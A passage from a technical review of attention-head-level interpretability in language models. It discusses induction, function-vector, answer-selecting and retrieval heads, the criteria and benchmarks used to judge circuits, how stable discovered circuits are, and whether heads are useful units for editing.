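| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests mainly on the two appearing at about the same point in training. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, and other kinds of composing heads might form in the same period. Their measure of in-context learning also ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 40-layer one, so it can't explain why larger models are better at picking up new tasks from a prompt.

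### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that ability directly. They gave 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) ten examples of a task and asked for the next answer. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Adding those outputs to a model's computation can make it do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

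To score a head, they first averaged its output ā over prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with ā:

score = probability of the right answer with ā − probability without it

This is activation patching, so the score doesn't separate the head's part from that of later feed-forward layers and normalizations.

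Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap, and in seven of the 12 models no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores are correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads of one kind, by replacing their outputs with their averages, while keeping the top 2% of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap widened with model size.

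The older measure is the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

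The comparison is not quite even, because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their measured effect on example-based tasks (different tasks from those in the final test) but chose induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. For that reason alone, one would expect removing the function-vector heads to do more damage. Redundancy may also protect induction, since Wang found that fixing the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large hardly affected even copying. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, which makes it less likely that the remaining heads fully replaced the removed ones but doesn't rule it out.

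Some function-vector heads may also be a more general kind of induction head. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the most effective heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but several of them don't show the induction pattern on random tokens. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no head changed in the opposite direction. The evidence therefore suggests that heads that copy literal sequences are not the main source of example-based learning in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't rule out a related mechanism that matches more abstract patterns.

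### Answer-selecting heads in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger model, Chinchilla 70B, which has 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers). It chose the right letter for 68% of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the level of guessing.

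They began with direct logit attribution, holding the final normalization divisor at its recorded value. They subtracted each component's average contribution to A, B, C and D from its contribution to the right letter, so a component that raised all four letters equally scored zero. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 whole feed-forward layers) made up 80% of the total positive direct effect.

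One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copies that letter. A label comes before its answer's text, and a position can't attend to later ones, so the label's position can't contain information about that text. Other heads must therefore bring that information to the end of the prompt. The most prominent of these is head 18 of layer 24, which attends to the text of the right answer and affects the correct letter heads through their queries.

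This head shows the limits of starting from direct effects. Its total effect was far larger than its direct effect, while the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for those two components, but suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. They also consider the frozen divisor a possible cause, although patching one component usually changed the divisor little.

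Copying the outputs of all 45 components from one prompt into a run on another mostly made the model give the first prompt's answer. This is good evidence that the set is sufficient for the last stage of the computation. It doesn't show that the 32 heads could carry out that stage without the 13 feed-forward layers, most of which specialize in one or two letters, or how the model found the right answer in the first place.

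The explanation of what the correct-letter heads compute held up less well. Their queries and keys could be reduced to three dimensions without hurting performance, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". When they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The claim that these heads select the answer is therefore well supported for the usual format but only partly supported as a general rule.

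Later work supports the general idea in other models without assigning it to heads. In *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the right answer's position among the choices. They trained a method to find a few directions that store this position, then replaced the values along those directions with values from another question. If the model uses the position, it should then choose the letter at the position taken from the other question. On easy science questions, it did so in 88% of cases in Gemma and 84% in Llama at the best layer.

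### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes a model's ability to find facts in long texts to particular heads. The test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks a question that the needle answers. A head gets credit for a token if the model is writing that token, the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the text, and the token belongs to the needle. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the score, which in symbols is

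retrieval score of head h = average over tests of |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the needle's tokens and g_h the tokens that the head retrieved. A head that attends to the right place for four tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.4.

The 2024 study found that models keep the same retrieval heads after further training on long texts or on chat, which suggests that the score captures something stable. But the score depends only on the attention pattern and the output text. It doesn't account for the head's values and output matrix, or for any later feed-forward layer or normalization, so a head can score highly while writing nothing that affects the answer.

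It also misses heads that retrieve an answer in different words, which Gema and colleagues were looking for. In their test on Qwen3-8B, removing heads chosen by attention hurt performance far less than removing the same number chosen by what they write. The older retrieval heads have some effect on this task, but it depends more on other heads.

A high score also does not always single out a few heads. When Gupta and colleagues adapted the score to IOI sentences, between 21% and 28% of heads passed the cut-off of 0.1 in each of the five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These sentences are short, so a head is much more likely to attend to the right name by chance than to a needle in a long document. The researchers then had to rank the heads by direct contribution to choose which to remove.

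### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues' study of the IOI circuit provided three criteria for judging a claim about a set of heads. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the output measure after ablating everything outside the set X. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone behaves like the model.
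- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, so that damage has the same effect on both.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the others such that |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing that head breaks the circuit but not the model. A circuit with both is complete. Each head also counts as necessary under the third criterion, because removing it matters once the other has been removed as part of the subset K.

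By this standard, the claims about large models have been tested rather lightly. The experiment with 45 components in Chinchilla comes close to a test of faithfulness. The experiments on induction, function-vector and retrieval heads remove heads from an otherwise intact model, which tests whether those heads are necessary for the behaviour but not whether they are sufficient.

The result of even a careful test depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues point out that zero and mean ablation define different tasks for the IOI circuit. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the heads that detect that a name comes next, whereas with mean ablation it only has to determine which name. They therefore warn against grading a search method by its overlap with a known circuit found with a different ablation.

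Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced scores with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has superfluous parts. They tested six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees.

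Some other checks are easier to pass than they look. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small and measured faithfulness from the model's whole output distribution:

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

Here KL is the divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the model, and KL_cut is the divergence when every connection is cut. For six behaviours that the program had not seen in training, its circuits contained all or all but one of the heads that earlier studies had named. But these circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections, enough to involve most of the model's 144 heads, so including a named head is not a very demanding test. Khadka also showed that random circuits of the same size were unfaithful, but this is expected of circuits that keep only a few per cent of the connections.

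### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark tries to make methods comparable by fixing the tasks, the prompts and the ablation. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the model. They build circuits C_k containing a growing share k of the connections and compute two areas:

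CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1

GIM did best on the circuit performance ratio (CPR). The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalizes any departure from the full model. If f were 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1 for the rest, CPR would be 1.25 and CMD would be 0.25.

The table gives CMD for some of the methods, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, easy science questions |
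|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG), connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward layers do much worse than circuits made of connections, partly because the benchmark counts all of a head's connections towards the circuit's size. If we count queries, keys and values separately, a first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing connections out of 32,491, or 1.3%, which is too many for the four smallest circuits in the benchmark. The result shows that many of a head's connections are unnecessary for a given task, but it doesn't show that methods choose the wrong heads.

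Very low scores also need careful interpretation because the area is computed on a linear scale, half of which covers circuits with more than half of all connections. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% of the connections and everything from that point on would get a CMD of 0.02. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 connections, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

Exact patching of single connections did not always perform best. On IOI in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CMD was 0.49, worse than the 0.02 for integrated gradients. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it scored 0.28 at ranking true connections above others, compared with 0.44 for random ranking and 0.81 for the best method. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and they add that the effects of cutting connections one at a time may not predict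 the effect of cutting many.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight newer methods. The best by CPR averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Another method recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. It matched or slightly improved the best CMD on several tasks but did worse on multiple choice in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. The paper lists results for the averaging method only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. No model in the benchmark has more than 8 billion parameters, so good scores on it only indirectly support claims about a model the size of Chinchilla.

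### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit that scores well may be one of many that would score equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average over prompts that has to be estimated from a sample. They computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts, and found that a given connection's effect varied widely even between prompts from the same source. This variation is in the model's behaviour, so it would remain even with a perfect method.

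Gradient estimates, including integrated gradients, add errors of their own. Choosing a cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by resampling, ran the whole search on each, and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either)

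Two circuits with 100 connections each, half of them shared, have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33. On three simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, small changes to the prompt wording, the corrupted inputs or the search settings often produced very different circuits. No method was consistently more stable than the others when several settings changed at once on the greater-than task.

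This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a diagram from a single search, but it is less clear how much it affects claims about a few strong heads. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so changes in weak connections near the cut-off can lower it a great deal even when the strongest connections stay the same. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the circuits from the same family of gradient methods as highly stable under resampling. Their toolkit scores whole components or neurons rather than connections, which may explain some of the disagreement. A direct test would apply both measures to the same searches and report how often each head appears.

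### Whether a head is the right unit

All of these claims assume that a head has a function that can be named. One objection is that a single head may have several. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that fit the definition of an induction head, because they copy random sequences, but also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching word when a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German. Another was tested on lists such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

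It is plausible that these heads do a single thing, which is to find something similar earlier in the text and continue in the same way. What counts as similar would then depend on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, which would make the label less specific. Random tokens contain little structure for the earlier layers to process, so a test on them may show only the simplest case of what these heads do.

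Yin and Steinhardt considered whether function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced performance, which is evidence against this. The Pythia results suggest that a head's function can also change during training, in which case a label applies only to one checkpoint.

The opposite objection is that many heads may share one job. Chinchilla has heads that mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. Lieberum and colleagues point out that these heads might determine the answer together, though none could do so alone. Ranking heads one by one would then miss the mechanism, which exists only in the group. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the group of 443 heads that Wang linked to copying in Pythia-2.8B.

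Smaller units may fit better in both cases. Lieberum and colleagues split each correct-letter head's queries and keys into an average over prompts and a deviation from it:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

Only the last term contained much information about which answer was right, and three dimensions of the deviations were enough to preserve the head's performance. The relevant unit here is a small subspace inside the head. Merullo and colleagues found something similar when they split heads in GPT-2 small into components.

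Mueller and colleagues call the question of what basic unit should replace heads "hotly debated", and they built the second part of their benchmark to investigate it. In the test of answer positions, the best method learned directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide, and scored 84% to 88% at the best layer. Choosing among the ordinary dimensions of the stream scored 80% to 82%, and choosing among the features of sparse autoencoders scored 67% to 70%. Features may be easier to read, but they were worse at isolating the variable in this test. The best method also requires a hypothesis about the algorithm first, which a search over heads does not.

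Another option is to build the units in during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with an extra module of labelled concepts just before the output. The module is additive, so each logit splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the split covers only the step from the concepts to the output. The heads and feed-forward layers that activate the concepts are still nonlinear, so dividing credit among them is as hard as before.

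### Heads for screening and editing

Defenders of head-level work can accept most of this and reply that a unit doesn't have to be fundamental to be useful. With one run per prompt, Lieberum and colleagues measured the direct effects of all 5,120 heads in Chinchilla and got a short list of heads to examine. Although the list was incomplete and its order unreliable, it helped them find the correct-letter heads and then the heads that supply their queries.

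A head also corresponds to a specific block of weights, which engineers can delete, compress or retrain. Seth and colleagues built their toolkit around such uses, with modules that use a discovered circuit for pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning. *From Interpretability to Performance* uses retrieval scores to decide which heads to optimize for long texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* argues that some methods for compressing a model's memory of the text lose facts because they disable retrieval heads.

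The work on compression by Gupta and colleagues illustrates the reply. They switched off a random half of the heads in each of several models and singled out the "unlucky" selections, which included most of the top ten retrieval heads. In larger models, the rest of the network made up for less of the loss from these selections. Selections that included at most five of the ten heads showed no steady trend with model size. An engineer could use this result to decide which heads to keep without knowing how the model retrieves a name.

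The benchmark also provides some support for using whole components as units. They did badly on CMD, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit search over whole components using integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the same approach applied to connections. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 1.71 and 1.64. Heads and feed-forward layers can therefore be good units for someone who wants a part of the model that performs well and doesn't need it to behave exactly like the original.

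Editing also has a simpler standard of success, which is that the model does what was intended and keeps its other abilities. If tests confirm both, a mistaken account of the head's role does no harm. The account matters when the edit has to work on untested inputs. For example, changing Chinchilla's correct-letter heads would probably do little on questions with numbered answers, where those heads hardly contribute.
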